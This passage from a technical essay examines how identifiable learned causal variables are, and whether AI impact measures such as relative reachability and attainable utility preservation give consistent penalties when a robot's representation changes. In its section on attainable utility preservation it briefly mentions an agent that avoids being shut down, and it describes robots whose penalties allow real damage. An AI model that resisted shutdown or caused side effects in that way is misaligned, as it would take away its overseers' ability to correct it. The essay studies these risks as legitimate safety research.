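Lee and colleagues obtain a faster rate when the mechanisms, as well as the camera, are linear. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the error in the estimated camera is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. Their method uses only covariances. An intervention that holds some variables constant removes their contributions from the images, so the method can find each variable's direction by comparing which directions remain in each environment.

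For any two variables, the method needs one environment where the first stays constant while the second changes, and another where the reverse is true. It also needs ordinary data at two different noise levels. The error grows if two variables affect the images in nearly the same way. The method can also miss an arrow if the effect is weak, and the minimum strength it can reliably detect rises in proportion to the number of latent variables. The learned graph could therefore omit a slight effect of the robot's action on something important.

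Zhang and colleagues prove that their estimator is consistent when the latent variables have two possible values. It first estimates the probability of each combination of values, then draws artificial samples from those probabilities and runs an ordinary causal discovery algorithm on them. The number of artificial samples must stay within a suitable range relative to the amount of real data.

### Approximate fit and approximate assumptions

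The tank shows why a nearly perfect fit can leave some mixing. Suppose a model replaces the level with W = V₂ + bV₁. It can fit the ordinary folder and the valve folder exactly, but in the hose folder it has to treat W as independent of the valve, which is slightly wrong. With a hose level of standard deviation 2, the model's average loss of log-likelihood per hose photograph is

½ · ln(1 + b²/4)

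For b = 1 this is 0.11, and a few hundred photographs would rule out the blend. For b = 0.1 it is about 0.001, and after 1,000 hose photographs the data would typically favour the true model by a factor of only 3.5.

That calculation assumes that the rest of the model is perfect. A network that approximates million-pixel images is likely to have other errors far larger than 0.001 per photograph, and training may reduce those without removing the blend.

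A small violation of the assumptions can cause an error that more data does not remove. Suppose the technician's hose does not quite cut off the inlet, so that the level in that folder is 0.1V₁ plus independent noise. A model that assumes a perfect intervention will then fit all three folders exactly with W = V₂ − 0.1V₁. Opening the valve by one unit raises W by 1.9 instead of 2. The error is no larger than the leak, but it cannot be detected from the likelihood.

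Experimental results differ on whether errors usually stay this small. When Wu and colleagues wrongly labelled some variables as intervened on, accuracy declined gradually as the share of wrong labels rose. In the light tunnel, noise that is hard to see cut the contrastive method's MCC from 0.89 to 0.29. Wu and colleagues' method is given the graph and models measurement noise explicitly, while the contrastive method has to learn the graph and doesn't model the noise.

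A theory of approximate identifiability would bound the error in the learned variables by how far the assumptions are violated. Lee and colleagues mention work by Buchholz and Schölkopf (2025) on this question for nonlinear ICA, where the latent variables are independent. The theorems for causal variables observed through a general smooth camera give no such bound. A designer who knows how closely a network fits the photographs therefore cannot use these theorems to calculate how much the learned level is still mixed with the valve.

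## Quantities that do not change with the remaining ambiguity

The designers may not be able to tell how much the valve is still mixed into their learned level variable, but some calculations with the learned variables give the same answer for every model that fits the photographs.

### Two laboratories with the same photographs

Suppose a laboratory in Oslo and another in Lima each fit a model to the same folders, and both models fit exactly. If a photograph has the code z in Oslo, it has the code A(z) in Lima, where A is an indeterminacy transformation. Xi and Bloem-Reddy ask when the two laboratories will still reach the same conclusion. They split a task into two steps. A selection s picks some latent points, for example by encoding photographs x, and a computation t turns those points into an output, such as a number or a picture. The task is identifiable if

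t(θ, x, s(θ, x)) = t(θ′, x, s(θ′, x))

for all photographs x and all models θ and θ′ that imply the same distribution of images.

Equivalent models differ only in how they code the latent space. Let Aθ be the model that results from recoding θ with A, so that its decoder is f ∘ A⁻¹. Xi and Bloem-Reddy prove that a task is identifiable exactly when replacing θ by Aθ never changes the output. Two simpler conditions are together enough:

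s(Aθ, x) = A(s(θ, x))
t(Aθ, x, A(z)) = t(θ, x, z)

A selection that meets the first condition is equivariant, which means that recoding the model recodes the selected points in the same way. A computation that meets the second is invariant, which means that recoding the model and the points together does not change its output. For example, the boiling point of water is equivariant because its value changes from 100 to 212 when the scale changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, while the fact that boiling water is hotter than ice is invariant because it holds on both scales.

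Xi and Bloem-Reddy work through three tasks. In the first, each laboratory sets a latent variable to a constant and decodes a picture, as researchers do when they simulate an intervention. Suppose Oslo records the level in centimetres and Lima in inches, and both set it to 10. Oslo's picture shows the water 10 centimetres above its usual level, and Lima's shows it 25.4 centimetres above. The task fails because 10 has no meaning outside a particular model. Setting the level to its median in the ordinary folder would work, since an invertible function on a line maps the median to the median. It would not work if Lima had learned a blend of level and valve.

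The second task is a common demonstration of disentanglement. A researcher encodes a photograph, adds a fixed amount δ to coordinate k, and decodes the result. The two laboratories obtain the same picture only if

A(z + δe_k) = A(z) + δe_k

where e_k is the unit vector along coordinate k. If this holds for every δ, k and z, then shifting from the origin gives A(w) = A(0) + w, so A is a translation. The laboratories would agree if Lima measured the same centimetres from the tank's floor, but not if it used inches. An elementwise difference is still fairly harmless here, because both laboratories would pass through the same series of pictures at different speeds. A blend is worse. If Lima's second variable is V₂ − cV₁, then raising its valve coordinate by one and holding the other fixed also raises the water by c.

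Testing for independence, the third task, is possible under more ambiguity. Suppose the laboratories can observe the valve opening and the level directly but do not know which causes the other, and each fits a model with independent components. If the valve is the cause, its opening is independent of the component that represents the noise U₂. If Oslo recovers U₂ and Lima recovers its cube, the test still gives the same result, because separate functions of independent variables are independent. The result would change if Lima had recovered 0.45U₁ − 0.89U₂, one of the blends that a single dataset cannot rule out. The laboratories also have to know which component to test, and Xi and Bloem-Reddy note that causal discovery methods can determine the correct order.

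*Task-Aware Identifiability* (2026) gives a related condition for when the observations do not reveal the whole state. The task must give the same output for any two states that produce the same distribution of observations. A wall that hides the valve therefore does not matter if the task is only to determine whether the water has reached the rim.

### Effects of learned variables and adjustment for them

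Even a change of units alters the average effect of one variable on another. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* that multiplying a cause by α₁ and its effect by α₂ multiplies the average effect by α₂/α₁. In the tank, opening the valve by one unit raises the level by 2 centimetres in Oslo's model and by 0.79 inches in Lima's.

If the recoding is nonlinear, the laboratories cannot even convert one average into the other. When the valve is open by one unit, the level has mean 2 and variance 1. If Lima's variable is the cube of the level, its mean is 14, but the cube of Oslo's mean is 8. The same problem would affect any penalty that averages a learned variable over possible outcomes.

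A learned variable is much safer as something to adjust for. Suppose a gauge on the handle measures the valve opening T and a ruler measures the level Y, but hot weather W affects both. The camera shows the weather, and the encoder has learned some invertible function of it. The standard adjustment formula for the average level after setting the valve to t is

E[Y | do(T = t)] = ∫ E[Y | W = w, T = t] · p(w) dw

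Adjusting for the weather W means grouping the photographs by weather, finding the average level in each group at the opening t, and averaging over the groups. An invertible function of W relabels the groups without moving any photograph between them, so the result stays the same. Yao, Huang and colleagues point out that W may consist of several variables, which the encoder may mix with one another as long as the mixing is invertible.

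They show the same for instrumental variables. An instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment and is independent of whatever else affects the outcome. If Y = βT plus other causes, and I is an instrument, then

β = Cov(Y, I) / Cov(T, I)

Recoding the instrument changes both covariances by the same factor, so their ratio is still β. In both cases the treatment and the outcome have known units because somebody measures them directly. The guarantee does not cover a robot that must read the level itself from a learned variable.

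### The strength of a causal arrow

von Kügelgen and colleagues look for causal quantities that do not change with order or elementwise functions, and they find one in information theory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two densities p and r is

D(p ‖ r) = ∫ p(v) · ln( p(v) / r(v) ) dv

It is zero if the densities are the same, and it grows as samples from p become easier to distinguish from samples from r.

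To measure the strength of an arrow V_i → V_j, they follow an earlier definition by Janzing and others. They cut the arrow and give V_j an independent copy of V_i as its input. Its new mechanism is

r_j(v_j | other parents) = ∫ p_j(v_j | all parents) · p_i(v_i) dv_i

and the other mechanisms stay the same. The strength is the divergence of the original joint distribution from the one with the cut arrow. For the tank, imagine that the inlet pipe leads to the valve of a second, identical tank. The level keeps its variance of 5 but no longer depends on the first valve. The divergence is ½ · ln 5, or about 0.80.

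Their theorem shows that this strength is the same in every model that differs only in the order of the variables and in elementwise functions applied to them. The strengths are therefore invariant to elementwise functions and equivariant to reordering, meaning that each strength stays with its arrow when the variables are reordered.

The core of the proof is that an invertible map cannot change a divergence. Let z = A(v), let ψ be the inverse of A, and let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of ψ. The recoded densities are

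p*(z) = p(ψ(z)) · |det J|
r*(z) = r(ψ(z)) · |det J|

The determinant cancels in the ratio, so p*(z)/r*(z) = p(v)/r(v) at corresponding points. Therefore

D(p* ‖ r*) = ∫ p(ψ(z)) · |det J| · ln( p(ψ(z)) / r(ψ(z)) ) dz
= ∫ p(v) · ln( p(v) / r(v) ) dv
= D(p ‖ r)

where the second line changes variables from z back to v.

This step does not require A to be elementwise. In the running example, the divergence of the valve folder from the ordinary one is 0.5 in every model that fits, however badly the model mixes the variables. The divergence between the two distributions of photographs is also 0.5, because the camera is an invertible map onto the set of possible images.

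The strength of an arrow needs one more step, because each laboratory cuts the arrow in its own model. With elementwise functions, the two cuts correspond, since an independent copy of the valve opening is still an independent copy after a change of units. With a blend they do not. If Lima's second variable is W = V₂ − cV₁, the strength of its arrow in ordinary operation is

½ · ln(1 + (2 − c)²)

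which is 0.80 for c = 0, 1.15 for c = −1 and 0.35 for c = 1. Photographs from months of limescale do not determine c, so they are compatible with any positive strength.

The causal graph is more robust to the remaining ambiguity than the strengths of its edges are. Yao, Huang and colleagues simulated 100 systems with three variables in which the first learned variable was a mixture of two true ones. A standard causal discovery algorithm still found the correct graph in 77% of the systems. They conclude that a correct graph is poor evidence that a model has separated the true variables.

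Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest comparing strengths between datasets to detect changes in a mechanism. If the designers have used the hose to separate the valve from the level, both laboratories will find that limescale reduces the strength of the arrow from 0.80 to 0.35, whatever units they use. Neither can use the strength to predict a level, since a valve that lowered the water by 2 would have the same strength as one that raised it by 2. The strength also depends on how people usually operate the valve. If the openings had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, the strength would fall to about 0.02, although a robot could still open the valve fully and flood the room.

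Laboratories whose models differ only in the order of the latent variables and in elementwise functions of them can agree on predictions if they use pictures instead of latent values. They can specify an intervention with a photograph ("set the valve as it is here") and report the result as a distribution of pictures. Each laboratory converts the photograph into its own code, applies its own mechanisms and decodes the outcome, so the differences in coding cancel. To compute an average level from that distribution, they would also need a scale for measuring the level, such as a ruler.

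### Distances along the decoded surface

Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, try to identify only the distances between latent points, not their coordinates. They were motivated by biology, where researchers treat the distance between clusters of cells as a measure of how closely cell types are related. When they retrained a model on the same gene expression data, the clusters were similar but the distances between them were very different.

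The goal is a distance that no indeterminacy transformation changes. One trivial solution is a distance of 0 between equal points and 1 between different points, which every invertible map preserves. But this distance does not distinguish spilling a drop of water from flooding the room, so a useful distance has to be informative as well as invariant.

Their solution measures how far the picture moves. As the latent point z varies, the decoded images f(z) trace out a surface in the space of all possible images, with as many dimensions as there are latent variables. A small latent step dz changes the image by J(z)dz, where J is the matrix of partial derivatives of the decoder. With ordinary straight-line distance between images, the squared length of that change is

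dzᵀ · G(z) · dz, where G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

The matrix G is called the pullback metric because it pulls the measure of length in observation space back into the latent space. Adding up the lengths of small steps along a curve gives the curve's length, and the geodesic distance between two latent points is the length of the shortest curve that joins them. It is like the distance a walker covers over hills, rather than the distance on a flat map.

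For a worked example, replace the tank's camera by one that records three numbers, the horizontal and vertical position of the handle's tip and the height of the waterline:

f(v₁, v₂) = (cos v₁, sin v₁, v₂)

Here v₁ is the handle's angle in radians, and it stays within half a turn of its usual position. Suppose Oslo has learned (v₁, v₂) and Lima has learned (v₁, w) with w = v₁ + v₂. Differentiating the two decoders gives

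Oslo: squared length = dv₁² + dv₂²
Lima: squared length = 2dv₁² − 2dv₁dw + dw²

If the handle turns by one radian and the water does not change, Oslo's code changes by (1, 0) and Lima's by (1, 1), so the straight-line latent distances are 1 and 1.41. The pullback metric gives 2 − 2 + 1 = 1 for Lima, the same as for Oslo. The straight line between the two positions of the handle's tip is 0.96 units long, slightly less than the geodesic distance, because it cuts across the arc the tip follows.

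The general proof is nearly as short. The two decoders satisfy f_a(z) = f_b(A(z)), so by the chain rule J_a = J_b · J_A, and therefore

G_a(z) = J_Aᵀ · G_b(A(z)) · J_A

A step dz in the first model corresponds to the step J_A · dz in the second, and by this equation both have the same length. A is therefore an isometry, a map that preserves lengths, which is the first theorem of Syrota and colleagues. It also preserves angles, areas, volumes and curvature. Their second theorem is that geodesic distances are equal in the two models, because A carries the shortest curve between two points in one model to the shortest curve between the corresponding points in the other.

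The theorems apply even to a single folder of photographs, without interventions or labels. They require that the decoders be smooth and one-to-one, have a Jacobian of full rank, and trace out the same surface, and that the latent space be bounded and closed. A may be any smooth invertible map, including the one that replaced V with U and made the flood invisible in one coordinate.

Straight-line latent distance cannot have this property unless the surface is flat. If it agreed with the pullback metric, G would be the same everywhere, and a surface with a constant G has no curvature. For the same reason, no flat map of the globe shows all distances to scale. The surface in the example is part of a cylinder, which unrolls flat, so Oslo's coordinates happen to give correct distances. Flatness is not sufficient, though, because Lima's coordinates for the same surface give incorrect distances.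 Forcing the decoder to be flat would reduce the remaining ambiguity to rotations, reflections and translations, but it would limit which images the model could fit.

### Agreement between trained models

Trained models never fit equally well, so whether geodesic distances are more stable in practice has to be tested. Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random seeds and measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in each. For every pair, they divided the standard deviation of the distance across models by its mean. They did this for models of three handwritten digits, with two latent variables and a decoder guaranteed to be one-to-one, and for models of celebrity portraits, with 64 latent variables and no such guarantee.

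Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances for both the digits (t = −8.64) and the portraits (t = −22.33). The reported p-values are both 1.00 because the null hypothesis was that geodesic distances vary less. Statistics this far below zero would firmly reject the opposite hypothesis. The 100 pairs all come from the same 30 models, so they are not independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

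A harder test compares models that differ by more than the seed. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) trained image models with two different kinds of latent distribution. The models' pullback distances had a correlation above 0.97, although the models differed noticeably in how well they fitted the data. The correlation between straight-line distances was 0.71 for handwritten digits and 0.61 for pictures of clothing. To save computation, the researchers measured the decoded length of a straight latent segment instead of searching for the shortest curve, which gives an upper bound on the geodesic distance.

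They also prove that two models have the same latent distances exactly when both assign the same distance to every pair of data points. Any invariant latent distance is therefore a distance between data points. The pullback metric gives one such distance, and training can produce another. They cite a proof by Balestriero and LeCun that certain self-supervised networks have the same straight-line distance if they share a training objective and data points.

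Distances can also make separately trained models comparable. *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations* (2025) describes data points by geodesic distances instead of latent coordinates. Oslo and Lima could each describe a new photograph by its distances from the same ten reference photographs, and their lists would match even though their codes differ.

If the laboratories cannot exchange photographs, distances may not be enough to match their codes. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues prove that the distances and the distribution of the codes determine A only if the data have no symmetry. Of 35 attempts to match models of celebrity portraits this way, 28 succeeded and seven matched faces to their mirror images. The tank also has a symmetry, because in ordinary operation, reversing the signs of both the valve opening and the level leaves the distribution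 and all distances under the three-number camera unchanged. Laboratories that compared only the distribution and distances could confuse a high water level with a low one.

### The choice of distance between observations

Geodesic distances still depend on how one measures the difference between two images, so they can still be small for a large rise in clear water. If the waterline hardly shows and the third number in the example becomes 0.1v₂, turning the handle by one radian still moves the picture by 1, but raising the water by 5 units moves it by only 0.5. Oslo and Lima get the same two distances, and both would rank the turned handle as a larger change than the flood.

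*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) raises this objection for images in general, because pixel distances match human perception poorly and are highly sensitive to changes that people cannot see. Measuring distance in the features of an ordinary image classifier doesn't fully solve the problem, since small adversarial changes to an image can also move those features a long way.

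Syrota and colleagues reply that most data come with units of measurement, which make the choice easier, and that stating the choice openly is better than leaving it to the training run. Their reply is more convincing for gene expression or a set of gauges than for a camera. The theorems also only compare models of the same set of observations. If a robot in another room has a different camera, its decoder's outputs form a different surface, and the same flood may have a different length.

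A geodesic distance also measures change in the whole state at once. If an action turns the valve and raises the water, the distance does not separate the two changes. Syrota and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has no preferred coordinates and so does not directly apply to many causal questions. A robot that is allowed to turn the valve but not to raise the water level therefore still needs separate variables for the two.

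In the table, "follows" means a quantity moves with its variable when the order changes, and "differs" means some transformation of that kind changes the quantity. The parents column refers to the surrounded-node ambiguity.

| Quantity | Order | Elementwise functions | Mixing with parents | Any smooth invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture after setting a variable to a constant | Follows | Differs | Differs | Differs |
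| Picture after shifting a variable by a fixed amount | Follows | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Average effect of one learned variable on another | Follows | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Independence of two learned variables | Follows | Same | Same if the graph implies it | Differs |
| Causal graph | Follows | Same | Same | Differs |
| Strength of an arrow | Follows | Same | Differs | Differs |
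| Effect between measured variables, adjusted for learned ones | Same | Same | Same if only the adjusted variables mix | Same if only the adjusted variables mix |
| Straight-line latent distance | Same | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| Divergence between two folders | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Geodesic distance, for a fixed distance between images | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Distance of 0 if equal and 1 if not | Same | Same | Same | Same |

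## How existing impact measures respond to a change of learned variables

The penalty in the tank example, plain distance in the water level, is cruder than most proposed impact measures, some of which avoid comparing variables. Alexander Turner, who developed one of these measures, asked in 2018 that an impact measure be "ontology-invariant": two agents that describe the world in different terms, but act in the same way with the same results, should compute about the same impact. In other words, scoring an action should be an identifiable task. In 2020 Turner stopped endorsing the list of requirements that included this one as a way of grading measures, but it is still a reasonable requirement for a robot whose variables depend on the random seed of a training run. The main measures meet it for only some changes of variables.

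### Differences between features

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give a simple version of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal to penalise changes in a huge number of variables. The designers choose features φ₁, …, φ_N and compare the actual state s with the baseline state s′:

d(s, s′) = E[ max over i of |φ_i(s) − φ_i(s′)| ]

where E averages over whatever is random in either state.

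Suppose the features are the learned variables. In Oslo's model, opening the valve by one unit changes the valve by 1 and the level by 2 centimetres, so the score, which is the larger change, is 2. In Lima's model the level changes by only 0.79 inches, so the score is 1. Changing λ cannot make the laboratories agree, because Oslo's score now depends on the level and Lima's on the valve. If the robot also tips in half a centimetre of water from a bucket, Oslo's score rises to 2.5 and Lima's stays at 1. If a model has the noise U₂ in place of the level, turning the valve scores 1 however strongly the valve affects the water.

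The formula that Armstrong and Levinstein themselves wrote down compares probabilities instead of values. Two possible worlds share a cell if all the chosen variables agree, and the penalty is

R = max over cells C of |P(C given AI on) − P(C given AI off)|

Continuous variables first need what they call "a sensible binning". If the designers convert the edges of the bins along with the variable, neither a change of units nor any other invertible function of a single variable has an effect. But R depends heavily on the choice of edges. Suppose the level is the only variable, and switching the robot on has the same effect as the new valve schedule, which raises the average level from 0 to 2 and leaves the variance at 5. With two bins, above and below the usual level, the probability of the upper one rises from 0.50 to 0.81, so R is 0.31. With ten bins that are equally likely without the robot,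 R is 0.25, and with a hundred it is 0.07, although the water level changes in the same way in all three cases.

Armstrong and Levinstein want enough variables for the cells to outnumber the particles in the reachable universe. Nearly every cell then has a probability close to zero, so R is large mainly when the AI makes one cell very likely. They mention that softer versions of the maximum could work. For example, adding up the differences over all cells would stop R from shrinking as the cells get smaller. The sum would not help with mixing, because if the binned variable is U₂ instead of the level, turning the valve leaves every probability unchanged and R is zero.

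Another of their proposals does not use chosen variables. It measures impact by how much of the later evidence an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on, where "telling" means that one hypothesis makes the evidence ten times as likely as the other. The less evidence the observer needs, the larger the impact. Recoding the evidence does not change this ratio, just as it does not change the divergence between two folders. However, detectability is a poor guide to importance, since a bright handle in a new position may be easier to detect than a flood of clear water.

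### What the robot can still reach

Relative reachability, the measure of Krakovna and colleagues, needs no distance between states. It compares the states that the robot can still get to with those it could have got to from the baseline. Let reach(x, y) be the highest average of γ^N that any policy achieves, where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ = 1, this is the highest achievable probability of ever arriving at y. The penalty is the average loss over all states y:

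d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_y max( reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

where |S| is the number of states.

Relative reachability depends on the states and the transitions between them, but not on how the states are labeled. In the four-state tank, none of the 24 rearrangements of the states changes the penalty, even those that mix valve and level, because the same steps still lead from one physical situation to another and the sum includes every state. The ambiguity that affected the feature-based penalty therefore doesn't affect relative reachability, provided the states are discrete and the two models agree on which situations count as different.

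The penalty can depend on which states the encoder distinguishes. Suppose a vase is either intact or broken, nobody can mend it, and γ = 1. Breaking the vase makes one of two states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Suppose a second encoder distinguishes 99 colours of intact vase, and the robot has paint and can turn any colour into any other. Breaking the vase then makes 99 of 100 states unreachable, and the penalty is 0.99. A third encoder ignores colour but distinguishes 99 arrangements of the shards, which the robot can rearrange freely. Breaking the vase then makes only one of 100 states unreachable, and the penalty is 0.01. If the room also has a window that is intact or broken and cannot be mended, the penalty for breaking it is 0.5 under all three encoders. Adjusting λ therefore cannot remove the differences for the vase without creating differences for the window. An encoder that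 merged intact and broken vases into a single state would give no penalty for breaking the vase.

With continuous variables, the designers first have to divide the latent space into bins, and an elementwise function then acts like splitting and merging. Suppose nobody can refill a tank, and the robot lets the water level fall from 10 to 5. With fine bins of equal width, half of the levels become unreachable. If the encoder has instead learned the cube of the level, its values run from 0 to 1,000 and the water is now at 125, so 87.5% of the values become unreachable.

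Dropping the average would avoid some of this. Krakovna and colleagues compared their measure, relative reachability, with a simpler one, unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But unreachability gives the same penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. In one of their gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), an agent has to move a box to reach its goal. The shorter path pushes the box into a corner permanently, and a slightly longer one leaves it movable. Either way, the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the original state, so the unreachability penalty is at its maximum for both paths. Agents trained with that penalty took the shorter path, while agents trained with relative reachability took the longer one.

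Krakovna and colleagues also suggest weighting each state separately, since people care about some states more than others, and averaging over a set of representative states when there are too many to list. Weights could make up for splitting if the 99 colours shared the weight of one intact vase, but the designers would need to know that the 99 states belong together. Krakovna and colleagues left the choice of weights to future work.

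### What the robot could still achieve

An auxiliary reward is a reward function, other than the task's own, whose attainable value a measure tries to preserve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a measure on such rewards and called it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest discounted total of auxiliary reward i that the robot could collect after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

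penalty(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
total reward = task reward − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

The scale is either the penalty for some mild action or, if the auxiliary rewards are positive, the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅). The penalty counts gains as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to collect almost any reward. Relative reachability is close to a special case that counts only losses and uses one auxiliary reward per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

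If an auxiliary reward stands for a fixed goal in the world, the penalty does not depend on the choice of variables. Suppose the goal is to keep the water below the rim, and each laboratory translates it correctly into its own code. The same sequences of actions then earn the same rewards in both models, so the penalties agree even if Lima's variables are blends of valve and level. But someone has to translate the goal, and the appeal of AUP was that designers might not need to state any goals, because random ones would work.

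In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues used 30 reward functions per trial, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Renaming the states makes no difference on average, because every state's reward comes from the same distribution, but splitting one state into several does. The vase example shows this for a robot patient enough to care only about the best state it can settle in. With one intact state and one broken state, the robot can get the larger of two random rewards before the vase breaks, which averages 2/3. Afterwards it can get only one, which averages 1/2, so the loss is 0.17 per time step. If the intact state is split into nine by colour, the loss is 10/11 − 1/2, or 0.41. If the broken state is instead split into nine by the arrangement of the shards, the loss is 10/11 − 9/10, or 0.009. Dividing by the sum of the attainable rewards changes the three losses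 to about 0.25, 0.45 and 0.01, so this scale term doesn't remove the dependence on how states are split.

The scale term removes a change of units only if all the auxiliary rewards share it. Turner and colleagues prove that if every auxiliary reward r becomes cr + b, with c > 0, the penalty is multiplied by c. When the scale is the penalty of a mild action, it is also multiplied by c, so the total reward stays the same. If one reward is a learned level and another a learned valve opening, each in its own units, the ratio between their contributions still depends on the encoder.

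Agents may behave alike even when their penalties differ. In the gridworld where an agent could wedge a crate into a corner, a penalty based on five random reward functions was enough to prevent this. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the attainable values of most reward functions rise and fall together. Similar behaviour may be enough for a designer, but these agents received the true state of a world with only a few dozen states, so the result provides little evidence about learned variables.

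An earlier version of AUP, in Turner's 2018 essay *Towards a New Impact Measure*, used no state variables. It defined the penalty over all computable utility functions of the agent's actions and observations. Changing the camera's encoder does not change this set, because every function in it takes the photographs themselves as input. The unit of impact was the penalty for making one paperclip, so a scale factor shared by all the utility functions would also cancel. But no robot can evaluate every computable function, and an infinite sum needs weights to stay finite. If short programs get more weight, for instance, the penalty depends on the programming language and the image format.

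### How much detail the states should have

The vase examples suggest that a measure needs states with the right amount of detail. One way to make this precise is to require the same score only across representations that never merge two situations with different true rewards. The true reward function is the one that captures everything people care about. Without this restriction, the representations would include one with a single state, where every action has an impact of zero, so a measure could meet the requirement only by giving every action a score of zero.

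The coarsest member of the set keeps only the distinctions that affect the true reward. If people want a vase in the room and don't mind its colour, this representation has one state for "vase" and no separate states for green and blue vases. An auxiliary reward for having a vase carries over to any finer representation, where green and blue vases both receive it, so an AUP penalty defined at the coarsest level stays the same. But a random reward drawn over the finer states may apply only to green vases. The robot then incurs a penalty for painting a green vase blue, and no reward over the coarse states could produce that penalty.

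Relative reachability is not invariant, even starting from the coarsest level, if it averages over single states, because splitting "vase" into green and blue changes the average. It is invariant if it averages over chosen sets of states, because the set for "some vase is present" includes the states with a green vase and those with a blue one. Both measures can therefore be invariant in this limited sense, but only if the designers define them over the distinctions that people care about.

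Victoria Krakovna accepted much the same conclusion in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. Krakovna thought an impact measure probably could not be useful without any information about human preferences, and suggested that preferences could enter through the representation or through the weights on the options. In an example from Stuart Armstrong mentioned in the interview, a robot might knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. People might mind if the water is special but not if it is ordinary, and nothing about the bucket or the pool determines which it is.

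An impact measure can fail if its variables leave out small-scale detail or include too much of it. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that attends only to large objects and works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will change the orbits of the planets significantly within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial in comparison. Lindner and colleagues point out that, in a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a different detailed state from doing nothing. The penalty is then high for almost every action, so the robot either stays still or, if the designers lower λ, can do real damage.

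Another problem is that the definition of the coarsest representation compares only the current rewards of states, not their futures. If people mind only wet floors, a half-full tank with an open valve has the same current reward as one with a closed valve. A robot that merged these two states could not predict whether the tank will overflow, so it could not compute what remains attainable.

The more serious difficulty for learned variables is that perfect recovery gives something close to the finest representation, not a coarser one. The identifiability theorems are about encoders that recover the complete state, including the colour of every vase. More folders of photographs can help to separate colour from shape, but they contain no information about which one matters to people.

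Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* traces the difficulty to starting from "effects on the world", and instead treats impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. Painting some cars pink has little impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has a large impact because it leaves few resources for anything else. Neither judgement depends on a theory of what cars are made of. Similarly, someone who learns that water consists of molecules does not change their view of how much impact last year's flood had.

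This account explains well why people judge impact as they do, and why AUP compares attainable rewards instead of states. But a robot using AUP still has to choose a representation, because it has to compute attainable values for particular goals. Goals defined on photographs don't depend on the encoder, but they may be about the brightness of a wall as easily as about the water. If the goals are defined on learned variables, they inherit any ambiguity in those variables. Lindner and colleagues likewise conclude that AUP still requires someone to specify which tasks might matter later.

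### An auxiliary reward taken from an autoencoder

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP with an auxiliary reward that was itself a learned variable. The experiment used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life and played on a large grid whose cells come to life or die depending on their neighbours. An agent moves through the grid, creates and destroys cells, and earns points for tasks such as building grey patterns in marked places. It is meant to leave green patterns alone, but its points do not depend on them. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

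SafeLife has billions of states, so drawing a random reward for each one was not practical. The training went as follows.

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a variational autoencoder learned to compress the recorded frames into a single number.
2. That number became the only auxiliary reward, and a network spent one million steps learning its attainable value.
3. The agent then trained for 3.9 million steps on its task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

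The formula had no scale term:

total reward = task reward − λ · |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

As a control, some agents instead used a random projection, which is a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken image. The table gives side effects as a share of those caused by an agent trained without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects with the autoencoder | Task reward with the autoencoder | Side effects with the random projection |
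|---|---|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher than without a penalty | Slightly reduced |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About the same | Not reduced |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Slightly worse than with the autoencoder |
| Building patterns near sources of random new cells | 39% | 111% | 52% |

A cruder penalty, applied to every cell that differed from its starting value, led to fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, where little moves by itself. In the fourth task, agents with that penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. Training times differed somewhat between tasks.

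Turner and colleagues then varied the settings on the first task. They tried autoencoders with 1, 4, 16 and 64 latent variables. When there was more than one variable, they gave each a random weight between 0 and 1 and used the weighted sum as the reward. In most cases, more latent variables meant more side effects. Their data suggest that rewards built from more variables are harder to learn, so the estimates of attainable value were probably worse. However, 16 variables showed promise when every episode took place in a new environment. Four or eight auxiliary rewards also gave poor results, although more rewards had helped in the 2019 gridworlds. Turner and colleagues had no firm explanation for this.

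The penalty reduced side effects at every number of training environments tested, even at its worst setting, but the size of the reduction is less certain. In these further runs, the default settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28% on the same task in the main comparison. Performance seemed to depend on which environments the generator happened to produce.

### Changing the sign or scale of the encoder

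An autoencoder with one latent variable can flip that variable's sign at no cost if its decoder flips it back and the assumed latent distribution is symmetric, as a standard normal is. Two training runs may therefore end with rewards E and −E. The highest attainable total of −E is minus the lowest attainable total of E, so

|Q₋E(s, a) − Q₋E(s, ∅)| = |lowest total of E after a − lowest total of E after ∅|

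One run penalises changes in how high the robot can make E, and the other penalises changes in how low it can make it.

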